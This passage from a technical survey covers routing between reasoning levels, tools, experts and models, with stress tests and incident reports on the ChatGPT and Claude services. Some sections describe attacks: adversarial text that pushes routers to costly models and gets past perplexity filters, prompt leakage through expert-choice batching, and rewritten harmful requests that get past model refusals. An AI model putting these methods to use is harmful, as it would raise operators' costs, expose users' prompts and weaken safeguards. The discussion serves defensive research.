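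A selector needs these reversals to raise accuracy, but they allow only small gains. A selector that used GPT-6 Astra's best level for each kind of task would average 51.1%, 1.9 points above always using maximum effort. The same calculation gives gains of 2.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each compared with its own highest tested level. These gains are probably overestimates, because the calculation uses the same results to pick the best levels and to measure the gains. Each kind had only about 47 tasks on average, so a 14-point drop is six or seven tasks. A selector that judged each task separately could in principle gain more, but it would have to recognise the tasks on which more reasoning does harm.

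Giving the models tools raised their scores much more than increasing their effort did. On 388 of the tasks, Guo and colleagues ran models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model act in many steps and, for example, enlarge part of an image. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, but it used nearly 44,000 reasoning tokens per task. The gain came mostly from looking at the image again. Across the four combinations of model and program, failures caused by missing a decisive clue fell from 154 to 110, while those caused by misreading depth in a flat image hardly changed (from 102 to 101). The extra steps also led some agents to reason their way out of a correct first reading.

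### Steering reasoning by strengthening two experts

In the systems above, the mode of reasoning appears in what the model writes. It may also depend on which experts a mixture of experts uses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that are unusually active when the model starts to reason. For a marker x and an expert E, they calculated

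$$\text{association}(x,E)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{p(E\mid x)}{p(E)}}{-\log_2 p(x,E)}$$

Here p(E) is the share of all tokens that the expert processes, p(E | x) is the share of the markers that it processes, and p(x, E) is the share of all tokens that are markers processed by E. The result is 0 if the expert and the marker are unrelated, and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose 30 answers contain 300,000 tokens, including 30 markers that open the reasoning, and an expert processes all 30 markers but only 1% of tokens overall. The numerator is log₂ 100, or 6.64, the denominator is 13.29, and the association is 0.5. The researchers then subtracted each expert's association with the marker that ends reasoning and with the word "Alternatively", which often announces a change of approach.

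The researchers multiplied the weights of the two experts with the highest results by 64 whenever the router selected them. Under the paper's formula, an expert with a weight of 0.1 would then have a weight of 6.4, while the weights of the other seven experts for that token would total 0.9.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 83.3%, a gain of three problems, and the average answer became 10% shorter. However, the researchers had used the same 30 problems to choose among 45 combinations of the number of experts and the multiplier. When they strengthened two random experts instead, the score ranged from 63.3% to 76.7% depending on the multiplier, a spread of four problems.

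AIME 2025 is a better test because it played no part in the tuning. DeepSeek-R1 again solved three more problems, rising from 63.3% to 73.3%, this time with slightly longer answers. A second model, Qwen3-235B, solved two more. But adding an instruction to DeepSeek-R1's prompt also raised its score to 73.3%, so the AIME 2025 results are no evidence that adjusting experts works better than prompting. Strengthening the experts too much was destructive; with five experts and a multiplier of 256, the model solved no problems and repeated meaningless tokens.

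This method keeps the same multiplier throughout rather than choosing one for each task, but its results suggest that the best setting depends on the subject. The pair found on mathematics problems lowered accuracy in physics from 91.9% to 89.5%. A pair found on chemistry questions raised accuracy in chemistry from 49.5% to 52.7% but lowered it in biology from 79.0% to 68.4%. Using the best setting for each of the four subjects would give an average of 77.6%, compared with 75.6% for the best fixed pair. This two-point gain again comes from choosing in hindsight, on small sets of questions.

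### Prose, code or a formal solver

Choosing a tool can matter more than choosing how long to reason, because a program can give exact results where a model's own reasoning is only approximate. For a problem with strict rules, a model can reason in prose, write a program that calculates the answer, or give the rules to a formal solver, which searches for values that satisfy all of them.

*SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system that represents a problem as a network of objects and rules, picks a suitable solver, and has a language model translate the network into the solver's language. Objects become variables, and rules become conditions on them. If the solver reports an error, the system returns the message to the model, which corrects the code. This repeats until the code runs or time is up.

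For example, in a race between Ann, Ben and Cal, Ann finished ahead of Ben, and Cal was neither first nor last. The model defines their places a, b and c as different whole numbers from 1 to 3 and adds the conditions a < b, c ≠ 1 and c ≠ 3. The solver returns a = 1, c = 2 and b = 3, so Ann won. If the model had mistakenly assumed that a higher number meant a better place and written a > b, the solver would have returned Ben as the winner. The code runs without errors in both cases, so the loop would not catch the mistake. *SymbolLKG* calls the output a rigorous proof or a logically valid assignment, but that is true only of the problem as the model translated it.

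Running code is also probably the best single method for problems with strict rules. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, it solved nearly three times as many algorithmic problems as reasoning in prose. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), which tested six models on 14 tasks, however, describes prose as better suited to questions of meaning and common sense. It adds that the choice is difficult because ordinary questions seldom contain a cue that either method is needed.

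In *CodeSteer* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had a tool for running code. It multiplied small numbers in text and wrote programs for large ones, and was right in both cases. For medium-sized numbers it was overconfident, kept working in text and was sometimes wrong. Suppose text is right on all the small products, 60% of the medium ones and none of the large ones, and code is right on 98% of each. If the three sizes are equally common, a selector that chooses as GPT-4o did scores 86%, and a model that always writes code scores 98%.

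GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models can reliably do much longer sums without a calculator. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol made mistakes only on sums of 300 digits or more, where a calculator would still have been safer.

### Whether a model can tell what a task needs

A selector of this kind has to recognise tasks that the procedure that uses less computation would get wrong. A model's predictions of its own accuracy are a poor guide to this. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 27 open and six proprietary models that read images. Each model received two examples of a kind of question and predicted how many of 100 new ones it would answer correctly. When two kinds of question differed in difficulty, these predictions identified the harder one in 52% of pairs, which is close to chance. The average score of the other models identified it in 94%.

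The models' predictions barely changed with their own failures, averaging about 84% whether a model had answered both examples correctly, one of them or neither. Different examples improved the comparison of two kinds of question to between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. An operator who wants to know which visual tasks need a tool would therefore learn more from other models' scores than from asking the model itself.

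A model may choose better when it has learned the choice through training than when it states an opinion, because it doesn't have to put its ability into words. Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with a separate router, a model with 7 billion parameters that judged how difficult each problem was. On AIME, the router sent 16 of the 30 problems to short answers, although even long reasoning solved only 28% of them. The system with the router scored 16.7%, random choice scored 14.7%, and Thinkless scored 27.3%. Thinkless had learned from its own successes and failures to reason at length on all 30 problems. On the easy GSM8K problems, the router did slightly better than Thinkless (85.9% to 84.2%).

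Thinkless was trained on mathematics problems, and its four tests were also in mathematics. Outside mathematics, a model that has learned when to reason can misclassify a hard task as easy, as the router did.

The consistency of a model's answers doesn't reliably show how hard a problem is for it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) slightly changed the wording of mathematics problems and checked whether a model's answers stayed the same. In some of its examples, Qwen3-8B gave highly consistent answers that were wrong, and in others it was right but its answers varied a lot. A selector that treated consistency as a sign of an easy task would stop too early when the answers were consistent but wrong, and waste computation when the model was right but its answers varied.

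When the system mistakes an easy task for a hard one, it uses extra tokens but, on most tasks, loses little accuracy. The opposite mistake is more serious, because the system answers a hard task quickly and the same misplaced confidence makes the answer look safe. In the example with easy and hard tasks, missing half of the hard ones lowers average accuracy from 88% to 84%, but accuracy on the hard tasks falls from 60% to 40%. If answers are easy to check, the system can check them afterwards and fall back to longer reasoning or a tool. Otherwise, it is safer to set the procedure by type of task, based on measured results, and to use the longer or more exact one whenever the type is unfamiliar.

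## Stress tests with unfamiliar, altered and hostile inputs

A selector learns from past tasks, so it may choose badly when new ones look different. The oracle gap helps separate the selector's mistakes from failures of the methods, because the oracle fails only when every method in the pool does.

### Unfamiliar kinds of query

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on two collections of queries with recorded answers. RouterBench combines seven older tests and has answers from 11 models. SPROUT combines six tests and has answers from 13. In some rounds, the researchers removed one whole test from the training data, then tried the trained routers on it. In ordinary rounds, queries from every test appeared in both training and testing.

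When accuracy was the only aim, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar tests. The table shows average scores out of 100 on SPROUT.

| How the model is chosen | Familiar tests | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| Ridge regression (a simple linear method) | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.7 | 80.4 |
| Avengers-Pro | 86.5 | 78.9 |
| Oracle | 97.7 | 97.7 |

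Routers that had gained about 2 points on familiar queries lost between 1 and 6 on unfamiliar ones. The oracle scored the same on both, so the models themselves had not become worse. The nearest-neighbour router missed 19.6 points on unfamiliar tests, of which only 2.3 were for questions that no model in the pool answered correctly. It missed the other 17.3 by choosing the wrong model, though some of those points reflect luck because each model answered only once.

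On RouterBench, the best single model scored 79.21 on the unfamiliar tests, and several routers got exactly the same score, probably because they sent nearly every query to that model. This form of routing collapse doesn't lower accuracy, but the router then offers no benefit over using that model alone.

*False Floors* (2026), a study of routing for safety, found the same behaviour. Its router distributed queries among the models when the data was split randomly, but settled on one fixed model when a whole group of queries was held out. The study calculates the loss from a shift by multiplying how often the choice changes by how much each change lowers the score on average. If a shift changes 20% of choices and each change lowers the score by 15 points on average, the system loses 3 points. On one collection, HELM, holding out a group raised both factors. The effect is not universal, as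 only two of the six safety collections met the study's main statistical test.

How much accuracy a router loses depends on how unfamiliar the queries are. *LLM Router* (2026) trained a router on science and engineering questions and tested it on the humanities and social sciences, where it lost only 0.74 points of accuracy. When the researchers removed every question of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, from the training data, the router lost 11.43 points. The paper calls this graceful degradation because the router still ranked the models' chances of success better than its rivals did, but an operator would probably disagree, given the size of the loss.

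In their survey, Moslem and Kelleher found that few published routers come with any explicit evaluation on queries unlike the training data, and they call this a real gap. Routers' gains on familiar benchmarks therefore poorly predict their performance on new kinds of work.

### Why similar queries mislead the router

Torti and colleagues traced the failure to the embeddings, which group queries by meaning. This works well on familiar tests, because about 96% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours come from the same test. The router can then look up which model is good at that test.

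When the query's own test is missing, most of its neighbours come from a single other test, which supplied an average of 78% of them on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues found that, of the remaining tests, the one that supplied the most neighbours was rarely the one that would have best predicted the differences between the models.

One reason is that questions on similar topics can have different formats. The neighbours of a mathematics problem that requires a written solution may be multiple-choice questions, on which a weak model can do fairly well by guessing. Its results on those neighbours then overstate how well it would do on the written problem. On SPROUT, only 59% of the neighbours of an unfamiliar query shared its format (multiple choice or free answer).

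### What improved the choices

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, *Family Adaptation*, stops relying on the nearest test alone. A classifier estimates how much the query resembles each of the known tests, and the router averages the models' records using those estimates as weights:

$$\hat u(x,m)=\sum_f p(f\mid x)\,\big(\bar r_{fm}-\lambda\,\bar c_{fm}\big)$$

Here p(f | x) is the estimated resemblance of query x to test f, r̄ and c̄ are model m's average score and cost on that test, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a new query looks 50% like arithmetic, 30% like common sense and 20% like programming, and cost doesn't matter. Model A scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on those tests, and model B scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The estimate is 0.73 for A and 0.75 for B, so the router picks B. A router that used only the closest test, arithmetic, would pick A.

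The other remedy replaces the encoder with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The researchers ran each query partway through the model and used the numbers at its 21st layer as the embedding. A model trained to respond to instructions has to represent what kind of answer a prompt calls for, and with these embeddings 90% of the neighbours on SPROUT shared the query's format.

The next table shows scores on unfamiliar tests, minus a penalty for cost. Each figure is an average over 13 settings of λ, which range from ignoring cost to weighing it heavily.

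| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Nearest neighbours, usual embeddings | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Family Adaptation, usual embeddings | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Nearest neighbours, Qwen embeddings | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Family Adaptation, Qwen embeddings | 0.716 | 0.777 |

Format explains much of the improvement on RouterBench but not on SPROUT. When the researchers kept the usual embeddings and allowed only neighbours with the same format, the nearest-neighbour router recovered about 92% of the gain on RouterBench and 27% on SPROUT.

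These gains are in the balance between accuracy and cost. When cost was ignored, the new embeddings raised the nearest-neighbour router's score on SPROUT from 80.4 to 82.4, which was still below the best single model's score. On RouterBench, most of the improvement came from better predictions of each model's cost.

Part of the routers' lead also comes from a weaker baseline, because the best single model is hard to identify in advance once cost counts. On SPROUT, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the baseline's score by 0.2 points on familiar tests and by 3.8 on unfamiliar ones. Presumably a cheaper model did well enough on the remaining tests to be chosen, then did badly on the one left out. An operator who replaces a router with a fixed model still has to choose that model from old data.

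### Rewording, typing errors and irrelevant text

A query's wording can also change without changing its meaning. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made deliberately strong alterations to 420 queries, using paraphrases, grammar changes, synonyms and typing errors, and counted how often each router switched to a different model. The last column gives each router's rank among 12 on a combined score for accuracy and cost.

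| Router | Choices that changed | Rank for accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 65% | 4 |
| NIRT-BERT | 51% | 6 |
| Azure Model Router | 46% | 2 |
| Not Diamond | 44% | 8 |
| MIRT-BERT | 39% | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 17% | 11 |
| CARROT | 11% | 3 |
| GraphRouter | 6% | 7 |
| RouteLLM | 0% | 9 |

A router's stability was a poor guide to its quality. The top-ranked router switched models on almost two in five queries, while RouteLLM never switched and ranked ninth. RouteLLM has only two models to choose between, and a router that sent every query to one model would also score perfectly on stability. Counting switches also doesn't show whether the answers got worse, since a switch between two models that both solve the query does no harm.

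Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, also measured the effect on accuracy. They wrote five variants of each query: one with typing errors, one with synonyms, one with different grammar, one fully paraphrased, and one with an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the weather. One of their routers was a language model that read descriptions of the available models and named the most suitable one. On RouterBench, it changed its choice for about 40% of the variants, and the rate was nearly the same for typing errors as for full paraphrases. One possible explanation is that the router only weakly favors one model for many queries, so any small change to the query is enough to alter its choice.

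Huot and colleagues built artificial pools of specialists to see how much altering the queries can reduce a router's accuracy. Each specialist got every query in its own field right and every other query wrong, so every error came from the router's choice. Nearest-neighbour routers did very well on the original queries, but on the altered ones their accuracy fell almost to the level of random choice. In the pool of 15 subject specialists, the language-model router was less accurate than the ten-neighbour router on the original queries, but its accuracy fell by less than five points on the altered ones.

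The researchers acknowledge that real models have overlapping abilities, so a wrong choice usually does much less harm than it did in these pools. The language-model router is stable, but it needs a call to a language model for every query.

With real models, rewording a query can change the answer even when the router chooses the same model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this for single models by counting how often a paraphrase turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right. A fair test of a router needs this baseline, because switching models did not cause the error if the model chosen for the original wording would also have failed on the new wording. The repeated test in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* showed that even an unchanged query can get a different result.

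Neither of these stability tests translated the queries. Translation may affect a router's choice, because Pichlmeier and colleagues (cited by Torti and colleagues) found that a standard way of making embeddings from a language model can group queries more by language and format than by topic. A router built on such embeddings would compare a Spanish question about tax with other Spanish questions, whatever their subject. How often translation changes a router's choice remains to be measured.

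### Changes to the pool

Moslem and Kelleher list outdated routers as a separate failure. If a supplier updates a model, a nearest-neighbour router's records still describe the old version. A new model has no record, so the router can't judge it until someone has run it on the stored queries. If a supplier withdraws a model, every query that would have gone to it needs a second choice, which the router may have ranked poorly.

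Researchers have measured these effects mainly by changing the pool of models in recorded data, rather than by following a live service through an update. When Huot and colleagues reduced a pool of 112 models to nine, the results depended on which nine they kept.

| Pool | Ten-neighbour router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| All 112 models | 65% | 97% |
| Nine chosen for diversity and accuracy | 65% | 92% |
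| Nine chosen for diversity alone | 46% | 87% |

Removing 103 models did not reduce the router's performance if the remaining ones were accurate and different from one another. Choosing models for diversity alone lowered the best possible score by 10 points, because those models were weaker, and widened the gap between the router's score and the best possible one from 32 points to 41.

Smaller pools also made some routers more stable. The language-model router was roughly twice as stable with the nine most diverse models as with all 112. Chance explains some of this difference, because a router that chose at random would repeat its choice one time in nine with the small pool and one time in 112 with the full pool. The nearest-neighbour routers did not always benefit, and on this collection the single-neighbour version became less stable.

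*False Floors* tested controllers that switch to a fallback when a safety check raises a flag. Whether the controllers improved the results depended on the fallback, and leaving one model out of the pool reversed the conclusion.

Commercial pools can also contain models that are no longer good value. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a random choice between a cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and an expensive one, Claude Opus 5, in proportions that matched each router's cost. The commercial router was significantly less accurate in 13 settings, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. The exception was the vLLM Semantic Router, which the researchers had fitted to training data from the same benchmark, so its advantage might disappear on unfamiliar queries.

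This result could be due to an outdated pool of models rather than a fault in the selectors, so the researchers also limited the random rival to the models available to each router. No commercial router beat the rival in this test either. In every setting, the choice of model was at most weakly related to the difficulty of the query. Most routers sent nearly all the queries from a given source to the same model. If the mathematics questions in a router's training data happen to be hard, the router learns to send every mathematics question to an expensive model, including trivial ones.

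The researchers then built a router that does send harder queries to the stronger model, and it was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. They conclude that a router adds little when the pool of models is well chosen. Each model beyond the best two or three mainly gives the router another chance to choose wrongly.

### Answers that depend on other people's requests

Services process many requests together in a batch to save time. In some mixtures of experts, the other requests in the batch can influence which experts a token gets. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains how this happens in a design called expert-choice routing, where the experts pick tokens instead of the tokens picking experts. Each expert has a fixed capacity

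$$K=\frac{\gamma\,T}{N}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, N is the number of experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. With 8 tokens, 4 experts and γ = 1, each expert accepts the two tokens that score highest for it. Suppose a token from your request scores 0.6 for expert A. If the other seven tokens all score below 0.5, A accepts yours. If two tokens from somebody else's request score 0.8 and 0.9, A is full and your token has to do without it. Your request is identical in both cases, and A works equally well, so any difference in the answer comes from the selection rule. As the paper's title indicates, the dependence also threatens privacy, since one user's results carry traces of another user's text.

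Designs avoid this problem if each token keeps its own highest-scoring experts and each expert accepts every token sent to it. The routers of DeepSeek-V3 and Command A+ choose experts separately for each token. The protection holds only if the software that runs the model does not add its own limit on an expert's load.

Some engineers have deliberately made a token's treatment depend again on the other tokens in its batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) speeds up a mixture of experts by letting tokens use experts that other tokens in the batch have already activated, so the chip has fewer experts to load.

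Even without a capacity limit, a batch can alter an answer slightly. Computers round during long sums, so the total can change slightly when the batch changes the order of the additions, and that difference may change which word the model chooses. This also happens in ordinary networks, but in a mixture of experts it can change which expert is chosen as well, so one might expect more variation.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by running one prompt in five different batches. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, produced two distinct answers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, produced four. When the researchers repeated the comparison five times, the counts were one for Qwen3-8B and two for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the experiment used a single prompt and the two models also differ in size, it suggests only that the mixture of experts was no less sensitive than the ordinary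 model.

### Images altered to cause mistakes

An adversarial image contains small changes, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network misclassify it. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) tested whether choosing among experts makes a network easier to fool. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mixtures of experts withstood such attacks better than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation.

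The result doesn't prove that choosing experts helped. A mixture of experts has many more parameters than a standard network that uses the same amount of computation, and larger networks are usually more robust. The researchers also found that changing which experts the selector chose had little effect on the answer, which they attribute to redundancy among the experts.

Their mathematical analysis shows that a mixture of experts can lose this advantage when the experts with the highest weights for an input compute very different things. Suppose a router uses only the top-scoring expert, and expert A scores 1.1 and returns 4, while expert B scores 1.0 and returns −2. An alteration that lowers A's score by a little over 0.1 changes the output from 4 to −2. If B had returned 3.9, the same alteration would hardly matter. Specialisation that confines damage to one skill can therefore make an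 attack that switches experts more harmful.

This work is four years old and concerns image classifiers. Later studies have looked for ways to train more robust mixtures. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) and *Robust Experts* (2025) both study convolutional networks, a common design for images, and the second examines adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) focuses on vulnerable experts and on balancing robustness against accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training usually reduces that accuracy, and it requires extra computation to generate the altered images.

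Attackers can also target safety training. If a model's refusals depend on a few experts, someone who can interfere with those experts may weaken the refusals.

### Text that pushes a router to the expensive model

Hostile text can also manipulate routers that choose between whole models. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can find short sequences of text that make a router send almost any query to the strong model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, whether or not the attacker knew how they worked, and it did not reduce the quality of the answers.

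Here the selector fails completely but the chosen method works as well as ever, so a test that measured only accuracy would miss the attack. The attack instead raises the operator's costs. If a service sends 70% of its queries to a small model at a price of 0.1 and 30% to a large one at a price of 1, the average query costs 0.37. If every query carried the hostile text, the average would rise to 1, which is 2.7 times as much, and the router would save nothing. A model that decides how long to reason probably has a similar weakness, since text that makes an easy request look hard could trigger long reasoning.

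One defence is to reject queries containing text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because sequences found by automatic search often look like nonsense. Shafran and colleagues found that an attacker can get around such a filter with sequences that look ordinary. An operator could instead limit how often each customer reaches the strong model. That would cap the bill but also turn away customers with many hard tasks.

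Inputs can waste computation even when no one is attacking the system. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* reports that some batches ran more slowly than slightly larger ones. The software had filled empty places in these batches with meaningless tokens, which the router sent to experts that no real token was using. As a result, a filler token added more time than a real one. In the paper's tests, preparing the software for every batch size used solved the problem by removing the need for filler. For general use, the paper recommends ignoring the router's choices for filler tokens.

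### Harmful requests sent to the weaker model

Routers can also weaken a system's safety when nobody is attacking the router itself. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave routers simple tasks that a weak model could do as well as a strong one, along with 50 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of the simple tasks and of the harmful requests that each router sent to the stronger model in its pool. The first three routers are open-source versions of RouteLLM, and the last two are commercial routers from Amazon.

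| Router | Simple arithmetic | Simple code | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| BERT classifier | 98 | 100 | 8 |
| Language-model classifier | 100 | 92 | 48 |
| Amazon, Meta models | 70 | 32 | 69 |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 64 | 30 | 10 |

The open-source routers had evidently learned to send mathematics and code to the strong model, however easy the task. Two of them sent nearly all the harmful requests to the weak model. These routers estimate which model's answer people would prefer, and that estimate does not account for whether a request is dangerous.

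In the experiment with open-source routers, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request, while the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all of them in their plain form. Errors on plain requests were therefore the router's fault, because it could have sent those requests to GPT-4o. When an attacker rewrote the requests to be more persuasive, the models were also at fault. GPT-4o complied with 60% of the rewritten requests, so even a perfect router could have stopped only 40%. Both models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the same problem can arise in any pool whose cheaper models have weaker safeguards.

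An operator can screen requests before routing and send suspicious ones to the model with the strongest safeguards. The operator then pays for that model on every false alarm, and the router still chooses the model for any request that gets past the screen. Giving every model in the pool adequate safeguards costs more to set up, but safety no longer depends on which model the router chooses.

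## Records from deployed services

Stress tests show how a selector might fail, while incident reports and product changes show failures that users met, how people found them and how long they lasted. These records can't show whether choosing a method for each task causes more failures than using one method for everything, because companies decide which incidents to publish and don't run a matching service without a selector for comparison. Complaints don't measure failure rates reliably either, since satisfied users seldom post and people who hear that a model has become worse may pay more attention to its ordinary mistakes. Product changes are weak evidence about accuracy because cost, speed and popularity also influence them.

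### The ChatGPT router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a list, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 replaced the list with a router. Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) that the router's options included a fast model, a slower one that reasons before answering, and a smaller version of each.

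GPT-5's router broke on launch day, 7 August. Altman posted the next day that the automatic switcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some queries that should have gone to the reasoning model never reached it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, and users posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. OpenAI also adjusted the router's decision boundary, which determines the model each query goes to, so it evidently thought the router misjudged some queries even when it was running.

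The fault Altman described was in the selector, not in the models it chose from. But nobody has published how many queries went to the wrong model, and the complaints that week had several causes. Many people missed GPT-4o, an older model that had disappeared from the list. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, suspected that ChatGPT sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined their contradictory replies, but he couldn't confirm it.

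Later that month OpenAI gave users more control. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes three new settings (Auto, Fast and Thinking) and a label that showed which model had produced an answer when the user hovered over a button. Altman's figures, reported by The Decoder, suggest that the router increased the use of expensive models, although some users had suspected that it existed to steer costly requests to cheap ones. The use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. Automatic selection therefore brought reasoning to many people who had not been choosing it themselves. The figures don't show whether the router picked the right questions or whether the answers improved.

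On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. These users now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said in its release note that the change was "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that the company was also counting on most people not checking which model they were using. Automatic switching stayed in place for Plus and Pro subscribers, and OpenAI said the feature might return for free users once the technology improved.

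None of these reasons is a measurement of accuracy. But if free users went back to their earlier habits, their use of reasoning models would have fallen from about 7% back to under 1%. The change also removed a safety measure, in which the router sent conversations that showed signs of mental distress to a reasoning model. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant had become better at handling these conversations. If so, safety no longer depended on the router detecting distress.

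ChatGPT has since moved away from choosing between separate fast and reasoning models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that one model would give both instant and reasoned answers to Plus and Pro users, who set the amount of reasoning with a slider. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button. OpenAI wanted extra effort to feel like the same model taking more time rather than a different model with its own tone.

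According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, paying users get GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, so the subscription largely determines the model. The levels of reasoning run from Instant to Extra High, and a further Pro level uses a third model, GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT can choose the format of the answer, such as plain text, a diagram or an interactive calculator.

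### What the GPT-5 safety tests measured

GPT-5's system card, the document in which its developer reports safety tests, explains the router but gives results mainly for the fast model and the reasoning model separately. These results don't show how safe the combined system is, and it could be safer than either model or less safe than both. Suppose the fast model gives unsafe answers to 10% of a set of risky prompts and the reasoning model to 2%, and they never fail on the same prompt. The system's rate of unsafe answers could then be anywhere from 0%, if the router always avoided the model that fails on a prompt, to 12%, if it always chose that model.

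In the system card for a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI says its tests of forbidden content cover only the model, without the other safeguards around it, so it expects fewer violations in actual use. That is plausible for a filter that blocks bad answers, but a router can also make the system less safe, as happened when routers sent harmful requests to the weaker model.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

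Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a routing failure. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August 2025, a bug sent some short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. The bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change accidentally misrouted more short requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

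About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect that many people because each of them sends many messages. If each message has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one error. Misrouting was less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

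Some users were affected much more than these averages show, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that handled a request usually handled the follow-up messages too. For example, if 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server, 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each will include 160 misrouted messages. If the errors are independent, those messages are spread across about 148 conversations, most of which contain only one. If the first choice of server holds for the whole conversation, all 160 are in just eight conversations, and every message in those eight is misrouted.

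Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy tests. A fault of this size has little effect on average accuracy. For example, if the wrong server lowered accuracy from 80% to 60%, sending 0.8% of requests there would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points. Chance alone moves the score on a 1,000-question test by more than 1.3 points about a third of the time, and a test would need roughly 250,000 questions to detect that 0.16-point drop. Even in the worst hour, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

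Two other faults overlapped with the misrouting. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. Symptoms varied by user and platform, so users' reports did not suggest a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the load. It began deploying a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the problem started, and finished on its own platform on 16 September.

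The other two faults didn't involve a choice of server, so a service with only one kind of server could still have had them. Anthropic's report shows that routing added a way for the service to fail, but not that it caused most of the trouble that summer. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system, where routing errors occur.

### A lower default for reasoning effort

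In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained that the model had become worse, and this time one cause was a change in how much it reasoned. With adaptive thinking, which Claude Opus 4.6 introduced in February (Fortune, 2026), the model decides how much to reason, and an effort setting influences that decision. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default setting from high to medium on 4 March because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen.

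Anthropic's own tests had found that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company had announced the new default inside the program, and it later added reminders and an easier way to choose the effort, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

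Anthropic's test results and its users' complaints could both be accurate, because a small average loss can include a large loss on the hardest tasks. The company published no breakdown that would show whether this happened.

Two other changes overlapped with this one. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The deletion was meant to happen once per session, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. Claude kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its text short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

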